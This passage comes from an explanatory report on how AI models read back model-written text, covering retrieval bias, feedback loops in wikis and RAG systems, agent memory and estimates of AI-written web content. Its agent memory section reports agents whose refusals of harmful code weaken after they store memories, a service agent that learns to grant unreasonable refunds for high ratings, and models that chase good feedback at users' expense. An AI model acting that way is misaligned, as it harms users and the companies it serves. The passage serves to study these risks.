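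*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) models ordinary and malicious AI-written web content separately. For the ordinary case, it used GPT-5-nano to write 20 web pages for each question, modelling people who use AI to turn search results into pages that rank well. A separate collection, written without the original documents, represented malicious contamination. However, the task was to answer questions, and a model that does this well may still be poor at judging a specific claim.

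*MIRAGE* (2026) is also about question answering, but one step resembles fact-checking. A small model judges whether the retrieved passages are good enough to use, and if they aren't, the main model answers from its own knowledge. This may protect an answer from bad passages, but it is a poor fallback for a model checking its own draft, because the claim goes back to the model that wrote it.

### Primary documents and independent checkers

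A checker can avoid this circle by tracing a claim to a primary document, however many copies of the claim exist. In the bridge example, the German notice existed before any of the model-written texts, and a checker that opened it would see that the inspection was only due in 2019.

The method depends on finding the document, which is difficult if the pages in between do not name their sources. The review of Grokipedia's articles found that they favored fluent narrative over attribution. The checker also has to read the German correctly, or they may repeat the translator's mistake. The notice shows only what the canton planned, so the checker would need another record to learn that the inspection was postponed. Models also write some primary documents, such as the email Copilot drafted for Lena, which is the original record of what she told Omar about his worktops.

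Using a different model as the checker avoids the writing model's possible preference for its own text, but the two models may have learned the same error. The checker therefore also needs evidence that does not come from the draft's sources. The evaluation in *MIRAGE* runs a new web search for each claim in an answer and does not give the verifying model the passages that the answering model used, so polluted passages cannot directly influence the verification.

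The writer and the checker can run separate searches and still rely on the same model-written page if it ranks highly in both. Audits such as *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) have begun to look for AI-written pages among the citations of AI search tools, but a page written by a person may also contain facts taken from a model.

A news site can test whether its checker uses evidence by rerunning the check without the evidence. If the verdict stays the same, the evidence probably made little difference. In the evidence-removal experiment, models trained on claims both with and without the supporting facts relied more on the evidence, and their accuracy stayed high. But a checker that relies more on evidence will also rely more on false evidence, so this training is most useful when the site has good control over its sources.

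Earlier verdicts are easier to control because the site stores them itself. It can leave them out, as Li and Bakker did, but then it has to research repeated claims again. It can also use an old verdict only to find the evidence behind it. In the bridge example, this would lead the next checker back to the same three English pages, so someone would still have to find the German notice.

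## Retrieving model-written documents as trusted context

A news site that stores its own verdicts can decide whether its checker reads them. A company's wiki is harder to control, because any employee can save text there and the company's assistant searches the whole wiki.

In an invented example, Nadia is planning a client dinner for her engineering firm and asks the firm's assistant which caterers the firm uses. The firm's wiki contains eight reports on past events, which together mention twelve caterers. The assistant finds some of the reports and names five caterers. Nadia saves the answer as a wiki page called "Recommended caterers". A month later, Ben asks the assistant the same question. It finds Nadia's page and names the same five.

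The firm has used all five, but nobody recommended them, and Ben never hears about the other seven.

### How the saved answer comes back

With retrieval-augmented generation, Nadia's answer reaches Ben in seven steps:

1. The model writes the answer, and Nadia saves it in the wiki.
2. Software splits the page into passages, or chunks.
3. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.
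4. When Ben asks his question, the software converts it into an embedding too.
5. The software ranks the chunks by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.
6. It places the best few chunks in the model's input, next to Ben's question.
7. The model writes a new answer, which Ben may save as well.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the chunk's embedding d:

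similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

To get q · d, the software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first represents how much a text is about caterers, and the second how much it is about the rest of an event. Ben's question is (3, 1), Nadia's page is (5, 2), and a typical event report, which covers parking and speeches as well as food, is (2, 5). The page scores 17 ÷ (√10 × √29), or about 0.998, and the report scores 11 ÷ (√10 × √29), or about 0.65.

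Nadia's page would score well even if she had written it herself. It answers almost the same question, so it repeats the question's terms and contains little unrelated text. It also fits in a single chunk, while the reports spread the same information over many.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) measured how highly search systems rank model-written answers. For each test question, they added five answers to a collection of human-written text, each written by a different model without looking anything up. With three embedding-based retrievers (search models), model-written answers made up 65% to 86% of the top five results. With BM25, a standard method that scores matching keywords, they made up 20% to 58%.

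These answers may have ranked highly because they addressed the question, or because the retrievers favour the way language models write.

### Relevance or style

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether style affects retrieval when the content stays the same. They had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite passages from scientific abstracts and Wikipedia, then searched a collection containing both versions. Human raters judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of comparisons, but retrievers based on neural networks tended to rank the rewritten version higher. Dai and colleagues named this "source bias" and linked it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Model-written text usually has low perplexity, and in *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the idea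 that retrievers overrate low-perplexity text.

Two experiments in 2026 confirmed the bias but traced it to training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that the biased retrievers had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. They therefore also tested retrievers before this training. They measured the difference between the retrieval scores for human-written and model-written text as a percentage of the average of the two, with positive values favouring human writing. After the training, the result for a retriever called Contriever fell from +19.9% to −25.5% on scientific abstracts and from +17.7% to −22.6% on Wikipedia. Before the training, another retriever, E5, strongly preferred model-written text in one collection and human-written text in the other.

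In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured model-written text in every collection, though not always significantly. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. For example, GTE favoured model-written text in 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text in 12.

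Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled examples. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more fluent on average than the rest and use slightly more specific vocabulary. Model-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to pick out relevant passages can also learn to favour that style.

Perplexity alone explains at most roughly 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores. Its correlation with those scores was between −0.02 and −0.03 across about 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity measured with the retriever's own network matched relevance about as often as chance would.

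These learned preferences can also make useful documents harder to find. According to *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026), this happens to relevant documents that lack the general qualities a retriever has learned to associate with relevance. A hastily written event report could be one of them. The effect of style on Nadia's page depends on which embedding model the firm uses, but the page's close match with the question helps it regardless.

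### Why the stored page looks reliable

The page's context also makes it seem authoritative. The assistant's prompt typically tells the model to answer from the passages the search returns, so the model has little basis for treating them as unreliable. The passage is titled "Recommended caterers", comes from the same wiki as the firm's safety rules, and is newer than the event reports. When the answer Ben gets cites the page, he sees a link to a company document.

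Wikis usually show who created a page, and some search systems pass this information to the model. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that telling three models who had written each source changed the quality of their source attribution by 3% to 18%, and that models could favour sources labelled as human-written. Nadia's name on the page could therefore give the assistant's own answer extra weight.

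### Ten rounds of answers

If Ben saves his answer too, the wiki will have two pages that list the same five caterers. Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of build-up in 2024 by feeding answers from five models back into the collection and searching it again, for ten rounds. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results had fallen by about a fifth since the first round, but the share that the models answered correctly had barely changed.

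Both trends have the same cause. The models' correct answers filled the top results with correct text, which made little difference because the models were already right on those questions, while their wrong answers pushed the correct documents down. After a few rounds, hardly any answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The paper takes its title from a theory in communication research, in which people who believe they are in a minority stop voicing their opinions.

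The fall in human-written text partly results from the design. If each of five models adds an answer in every round, ten rounds produce 50 documents written specifically for each question, enough to fill the top 50 even if the search is unbiased.

### RAG Collapse

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, repeated a similar loop with newer models and measured how much the answers varied. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, making more than a million calls to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Druck and Smith both work at Graphite Growth, a search-marketing company, so they have a professional interest in which names AI answers mention.

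Most of the questions, which Druck and Smith call entity questions, ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest, which they call editorial questions, are open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They left out questions with a single correct answer, because identical answers to those are desirable.

Each simulation starts with at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for the question in January 2026. In every round, the model answers the question ten times from the pages in its input. It then expands one or more of its answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer. The three designs differ in how the articles enter later rounds. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones:

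| Design | What happens in each round | Rounds | Entity questions collapsed at the end | Editorial questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace all the pages | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original page | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One article joins a pool that keeps the original pages, and a search picks the ten best chunks | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

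An entity question counts as collapsed when all ten answers in a round name exactly the same things. An editorial question counts as collapsed when GPT-5.2 labels all ten sampled pairs of answers as paraphrases.

By these definitions, 1,216 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. More than half of the simulations came from a larger run of the Search design, in which 73.9% of 742 entity questions and 83.3% of 102 editorial questions collapsed. About 8% of the simulations met the definition in the first round, before any article had entered, and many of those were editorial questions. In a control without self-authored articles, the answers did not collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling.

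Other models behaved similarly in the Replace One design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 91.7% of entity questions and 97.8% of editorial questions collapsed. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 80.0% and 68.9%.

### How a list of streamers settles

One question about Twitch, a live video platform, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In the first round, GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers. Kai Cenat was in all ten, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. By the fifth round of Replace One, every streamer was in either all of the answers or none. xQc was in all of them, and Ninja, who had often appeared in the early answers, was in none.

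When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, a different set of streamers survived each time. Names that were popular at the start were more likely to survive, but across the experiments, about 7% to 10% of those that appeared in every initial answer were gone by the end. Questions were more resistant to collapse when their first answers were longer and named more things, though the correlations were modest.

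Chance alone would reduce the variety to some extent. Suppose that a streamer appears on a share p of ten pages, that each of ten new answers mentions the streamer with probability p, and that these answers become the next ten pages. The variety p × (1 − p) is highest when half of the pages mention the streamer and zero when all or none do. On average, it shrinks by a tenth per round:

expected variety after n rounds = 0.9ⁿ × p × (1 − p)

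By chance alone, about 39% of the original variety would remain after nine rounds. Complete collapse requires zero variety for every streamer at once, so chance is too slow to explain why 88.1% of entity questions had collapsed by the tenth round of Replace All. The models also exaggerated majorities. A name generally appeared in more answers than pages, and the number of answers levelled off once about five pages mentioned it. A common name therefore tends to become more common with each round.

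### The effect of a single article

Collapse began much earlier than Replace One's gradual design would suggest. In the second round, when a single article had replaced one page out of five to ten, 22.8% of entity questions had already collapsed, compared with 28.7% when articles replaced all of the pages. For editorial questions, the figures were 50.9% and 64.9%, but 21% and 30% of these had already met the definition of collapse in the first round.

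The models relied heavily on that one article. They cited self-authored articles 38.9% of the time, original pages that a detector classed as AI-written 9.4% of the time, and other original pages 7.4% of the time. Model-written text in general does not seem to have been enough to cause collapse, since the detector classed about 40% of the original pages as AI-written, yet only 3% of entity questions had collapsed in the first round.

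The articles might be better sources. To check this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They used a model because a model was also choosing what to cite. The articles scored higher than the original pages for answering the question directly (by 1.23 points), relevance, thoroughness and organisation, and tied with them on accuracy.

Among the 193 sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited the self-authored ones 38.2% of the time and the original ones 13.3% of the time. In a regression that controlled for all eight qualities, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while being an AI-written original page added nothing.

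This is good evidence that the articles had some advantage beyond the measured qualities, but the cause may not be self-recognition or a preference for the model's own style. The model wrote each article from an answer that drew on the same pages the article now competes with, so the article summarises those pages and agrees with the conclusion the model is likely to reach again. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate content from style, and they have not yet tested whether one model also over-cites another's articles. In the older experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, models favoured a sibling model's passages almost as strongly as their own.

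### How realistic the loop is

Replace All and Replace One assume that a search would return the new articles. The Search design tests this assumption, and the software retrieved self-authored chunks more often than their share of the pool would predict. Druck and Smith suggest that these chunks may be closer in meaning to the question, but they did not investigate the cause. Larger chunks led to more collapse, which is consistent with a complete answer in one chunk having an advantage.

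None of the simulations adds new human writing. On the web, people keep publishing lists of streamers, and some of these would compete with the articles, so the 79.6% does not predict results for web search. The simulation may be closer to a small company wiki, where few people have a reason to write about caterers once a page about them exists.

Filtering out AI-written pages or near-duplicates might slow the collapse, though Druck and Smith did not test either.

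### Many synthetic pages, no loop

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, by three researchers at the internet company Naver, examines accuracy. For each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, they collected ten pages through Google. They then added 20 model-written pages, one per round, until these made up 67% of the pool. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from the top ten. The ordinary model-written pages combined information from the original ones, while the misleading pages contained plausible but false names and figures. The results after the last round were:

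| Pages added | Ranked by | Added pages in the top ten | Added pages among citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | – | – | 68.2% |
| None | GPT-5-nano | – | – | 68.4% |
| Ordinary | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary | GPT-5-nano | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

Ordinary pages were overrepresented in the top ten with both methods, so the advantage does not depend on a neural retriever. GPT-5-nano was prompted to write as a specialist in search rankings and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, which would help with any ranking method.

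Accuracy held up because the ordinary pages were good. A larger model judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages and 38.4% of the misleading ones. With BM25, misleading pages reached the top ten results fairly often, but the answering model almost never cited them.

The Naver experiment has no feedback, although the paper's title resembles that of *RAG Collapse*. The researchers generated all of the pages in advance and returned no answers to the pool. Their results show how far model-written pages can dominate search results, but they did not measure how much repeated answers varied. Druck and Smith, who did not measure correctness, show how much answers narrow when a model rereads them.

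The findings are compatible, and accuracy tests alone would miss both problems. Ben's answer would pass a test of whether the assistant names caterers the firm has used.

### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can run the same loop without a wiki by saving information about what it did after each task and searching for similar cases before the next one. Some agents save trajectories, which record every action and its result. Others save rules, summaries or procedures that a model has drawn from the trajectories.

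Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. According to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), this helps when the stored case is good but passes on the error when it is not. When the researchers added noise to the initial memory of AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's path, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even when the memory stayed fixed. These errors spread without an attacker, although attackers can also plant false memories.

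Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that harmless memories can weaken a model's safety training. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. Adding these strategies to its input lowered its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline was an empty memory, so part of the change may come from having any long text about coding in the input.

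The same researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, testing it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

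A broader test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the test shows how models react to misleading memories but not how often agents store them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models made such choices without the memories.

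Agents acted somewhat more safely when told that memories are "for reference only" and that they must decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### When stored experience helps

Despite these risks, agents with a memory usually outperform agents without one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science exercises, all in simulated environments. Three open models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new ones. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task type, the results were:

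| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% | – |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Trajectories, plus temporary advice for each task | 59.9% | 9.3 |

In the last design, which the researchers propose, a model can write advice based on the trajectories before a task, but the system deletes the advice afterwards. When they stored the advice instead, the success rate fell in all four settings they tested. The largest drop was on household tasks with Llama 4 Scout, from 54.7% to 26.7%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate on the same tasks fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

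Wang and colleagues propose that errors in stored rules can recur. Suppose an agent adopts a rule to look for the microwave in the cupboards. Its later trajectories will show it searching the cupboards. If someone deletes the rule, a model reading those trajectories may write it again.

The direct evidence for this is weak. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules that descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make those rules look harmful even if they were sound.

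*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that raw trajectories can also lead to errors when the new situation differs slightly from the old one. It recommends general rules drawn from many cases. Temporary advice is a compromise, since a model writes it for the task at hand.

Stored rules help most when they are correct. Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps. The agent completed 23% of them without stored rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect rules is about one task, so it could be chance. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule before storage raised success with rule-based memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of vetted rules to the design with temporary advice lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

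Summaries can also save money because they are shorter than the trajectories behind them, but only if they save more over later tasks than they cost to write and don't lead the agent to take unnecessary steps. In these experiments, agents with stored rules made slightly more calls per task than agents with trajectories. A low number of calls can also be misleading. On the science exercises, Llama 4 Scout with both kinds of memory made only 1.2 calls per task but completed 7% of the tasks.

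## How often models read model-written text

The experiments on retrieval and agent memory put model-written text into the input on purpose, so they do not show how often it gets there in ordinary use. Most published figures do not show this either.

Suppose a travel agency's wiki has 1,000 pages, of which models wrote 300, or 30%. In one week, staff ask the agency's assistant 200 questions. The search returns at least one model-written page for 120 of them, and at least one page written by the assistant's own model for 30. The rate of reingestion is therefore 60% in the broad sense and 15% in the strict sense. The share of model-written pages does not determine either rate, since both would be zero if the searches returned only pages that people wrote.

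Nearly all the available statistics show only how much text models write.

### Code

Salem and colleagues cite leaders at Microsoft and Google as saying that 20% to 30% of new code was AI-produced or AI-assisted. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's share has since risen to 75%, from 50% in autumn 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its figure of about 30% for Microsoft dates from April 2025.

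These are the companies' own figures, and companies may differ on whether a function still counts as generated after an engineer rewrites half of it. A survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, has a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the survey's 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

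*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish human-written Python functions from AI-written ones. The human functions dated from 2018, before capable coding models existed. To create the AI functions, one model described a human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. On GitHub, the classifier attributed 28% of the most experienced developers' code and 41% of newcomers' code to AI.

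Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million public repositories for traces of coding agents: the agents' own accounts, credits in commit messages, tags on author names and configuration files. By April 2026, the agents they could identify were making over 320,000 commits a month. This count is a minimum, and searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. In data up to October 2025, a search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, but a search that included commit messages found 850,157.

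*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also gives a minimum estimate of AI use, reporting traces of AI in 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) across 2,135 open-source AI repositories by the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers commented on these pull requests at 36% of the early 2024 rate, so they may be catching fewer faults before the code becomes input to another session.

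One of Khosravani and Mockus's counts comes closer to measuring reingestion. By April 2026, 21,078 projects contained instruction files for Claude, and 63.6% of these also had commits credited to Claude. These projects, about 13,400 in all, had both code written by Claude and instructions for its later sessions, so Claude has very probably reread its own code in many of them. The count does not show how often this happened, or whether the same version of Claude wrote and read the code.

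### Business writing and peer reviews

The best figures for business writing, now two years old, come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers texts from January 2022 to September 2024. The paper uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a whole collection models wrote or modified, without classifying individual documents. By late 2024, the share was about 18% in consumer complaints about financial services, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in job postings by small firms.

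Growth in the share of model-written text seemed to level off in 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption had reached its limit or that newer models' writing had become harder to recognise. If the second explanation is right, the same method would underestimate the share today. The collections consist mostly of public or formal documents and do not include emails and support tickets, which office assistants read every day.

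Salem and colleagues cite an analysis that found that language models had substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the peer review text at several machine learning conferences. This figure is also from the early years of ChatGPT and is probably too low for 2026. Models reingest this text if, for example, an editor asks one to summarise a paper's reviews.

### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough count of web pages. It analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

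How much model-written text an assistant reads depends on which sites its searches return. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. AI-generated text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group and 5.8% on government (.gov) sites. An assistant that favours prominent or official sites will therefore read less model-written text than the web average suggests, while one that searches for local businesses may read more.

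AI-generated text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* found that 49.9% of English-language articles published in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated, based on the average of three detectors. This share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Salem and colleagues cite 74.2% of new web pages in April 2025, but that figure includes pages with any AI-generated material.

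*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for existing pages. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date, and these are not a random subset.

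### What detectors get wrong

AI-text detectors make two kinds of error: they flag some human text and miss some model-written text. If a detector catches a share c of model-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and the true share of model-written pages is a, then

flagged share = c × a + f × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives the corrected share:

a = (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose a detector catches 72% of model-written pages and flags 20% of all pages. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the corrected share of model-written pages is (0.20 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or about 27%. If it wrongly flags 4.5%, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%.

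Both values of f come from Open Pangram, a freely available detector. Visokay and colleagues set it to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when hardly any online text was model-written, and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. The errors clustered on certain websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. The researchers therefore estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page.

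Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram but did not correct for its errors. Correcting with f at 1% and c at 72% would raise their figure only from 10% to about 13%, so the missing correction explains little of the gap between their figure and the 32.8%. The two teams also extracted text differently and used different cut-offs for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These choices may matter more than the correction.

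Text that people and models wrote together is especially hard to count. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on 258 such essays and scientific texts, in which models had typically written about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of them and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Reingested text is often mixed in this way because people edit drafts before sending or saving them.

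### Pages that AI search tools cite

Citations come closest to a direct measurement of reingestion, because when an AI search tool cites a page, the page's text has normally been in the model's input. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions and classified them with GPTZero, a commercial detector. It classified 38.9% of the pages from January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% (95% interval 41.7 to 43.7) of those in a new collection from early June.

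The interval accounts for the number of pages but not for the choice of questions. Druck and Smith took many of the questions from popular Google searches and dropped any for which ChatGPT did not search the web. Of about 1,000 questions, 843 were entity questions, which ask for comparisons. Marketers want their brands in these answers, so they have a reason to publish many pages on these topics. In June, GPTZero classed 45.8% of the pages cited for comparisons as AI-generated, compared with 27.5% of those cited for open-ended questions. An equal mix of the two would give about 37%.

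GPTZero labels a page "Human", "Mixed" or "AI", and Druck and Smith counted mixed pages as AI-generated. This suits a study of reingestion, since a page with one model-written paragraph still puts model-written text into the input. The 42.7% figure is therefore a share of pages, not of words. Graphite applied the same rule to its sample of web articles, 6.4% of which were mixed.

When Graphite tested GPTZero under this rule, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.07% of articles written by three recent models. Correcting for these error rates changes the June figure only slightly, to 41.9%. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had edited, and not all the pages ChatGPT cites are articles.

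*Synthetic Sources?* suggests that GPTZero misses far more AI-written text in practice. GPTZero and the commercial version of Pangram both classified 400 prepared texts perfectly, but each missed about 30% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written content. People may have written some of those articles, in which case the detectors missed less than 30%. If GPTZero missed 30% of the AI-written pages that ChatGPT cited, the true AI-written share in June would be about 61%. If it instead wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written pages and missed almost no AI-written ones, the true share would be about 36%.

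The same audit found much less AI-generated text among citations. It put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four search tools and classified the cited pages with Pangram. About 16% of the pages it could read were AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

Several differences could explain why ChatGPT's share is 7.3% here and 42.7% in Druck and Smith's data. Government sites and scientific publishers are prominent among the audit's sources, as expected for its topics. The audit also left out pages that Pangram labelled "Possibly AI". To calculate the 7.3%, the researchers treated pages whose text they could not collect as not AI-generated.

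An earlier count by Graphite falls in between, with 18% of articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity found to be AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). For that count, Graphite used another detector, Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles. Graphite still maintains that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the results of its employees Druck and Smith.

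### The chance of at least one model-written document

An answer usually draws on several documents, so the chance that at least one is model-written is higher than the share for a single document. If q is the share of model-written documents among those retrieved and k is the number retrieved, the chance is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The term (1 − q)ᵏ is the chance that people wrote all k documents. With the June figure and five documents,

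P = 1 − 0.573⁵ ≈ 0.94

For reingestion in the strict sense, q counts only documents that the reading model itself wrote. Nobody has measured their share of all model-written documents. If it were a quarter, a figure invented for this example, q would be 0.427 ÷ 4, or about 0.107, and P would be about 43%.

The table repeats the calculation with the audit's lower figure for ChatGPT, and with 15 documents, which is close to the average number of sources ChatGPT cited per answer in the audit:

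| Model-written share | Documents retrieved | At least one model-written | At least one self-authored (invented quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.7% | 5 | 94% | 43% |
| 42.7% | 15 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 7.3% | 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 7.3% | 15 | 68% | 24% |

The formula assumes that the documents are independent, so that finding one model-written page doesn't make the next more likely to be model-written. Real searches don't meet this assumption, because some topics have far more AI-generated pages than others. Suppose that q is 80% for half of all questions and 5.4% for the other half. The average is still 42.7%, but the chance of at least one model-written document among five is nearly 100% for the first half and 24% for the second. The overall chance is therefore 62%, not the 94% given by the formula.

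Both studies of citations also counted each page once, no matter how many answers cited it. In the audit, the 25 most cited websites accounted for 23.8% of citations but 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. If popular pages are more often human-written, q is lower for a typical retrieved document than for a typical page in the collection.

### What logs could show

No published study appears to have measured reingestion directly by counting the model-written text in logs of the inputs that models receive in real use.

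WildChat is a public log of almost a million real ChatGPT conversations, and help with writing is the most common type of request in it, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). Researchers could separate pasted text from typed text and run a detector of model-written text on the pasted passages. However, detectors are weakest on short texts, and many pasted passages are short. Researchers can also learn little from a chat log about the code files, inboxes and ticket systems that other assistants read. Companies hold those records and have good reasons to keep them private.

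Measuring strict reingestion would also require identifying the model that wrote each text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests this kind of attribution with texts by 34 models from 11 companies. The models wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from a shared set of 25 prompts per category. The stories have a median length of about 2,000 words, far longer than a support reply, and none of the categories resembles code.

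Even an accurate count would soon be out of date. On the day a company switches to a new model, none of its stored text is self-authored in the strict sense. The self-authored share then grows as the new model writes, and returns to zero at the next switch.

### From prevalence to the assumption

Taken literally, the assumption that a model never reingests its own output is false, because some ordinary products return a model's output to it. Zendesk's auto assist reads replies that it drafted earlier in the same ticket, and Claude Code loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions. Salem and colleagues are therefore right to reject the assumption.

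A designer could fall back on a weaker assumption, that reingestion happens but is too rare to matter. This can be true of a particular system, and whether it is depends on three quantities:

expected harmful cases = requests × share containing self-authored text × chance of harm from that text

Suppose a system handles a million requests a year, and text the model wrote itself causes harm in one of every 1,000 requests that contain it. The designer should expect 10 harmful cases a year if 1% of requests contain such text, and 430 if 43% do. A designer usually knows the number of requests, but not what share of them contain such text or how often it causes harm.

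By a rough estimate from the probability formula, a system that retrieves five documents per request has less than a 5% chance of including one the model wrote itself if such documents make up no more than about 1% of what the search returns. An archive of contracts signed before 2022 would easily stay under that limit, but a wiki where employees save the assistant's answers could exceed it within weeks, because those answers tend to rank highly when people ask the same questions again.

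## How attacks use text that models store and read again

Most of the errors described so far got into stored text by accident. An outsider can also put one there on purpose, because assistants read and summarise messages that anyone can send.

### One email from a stranger

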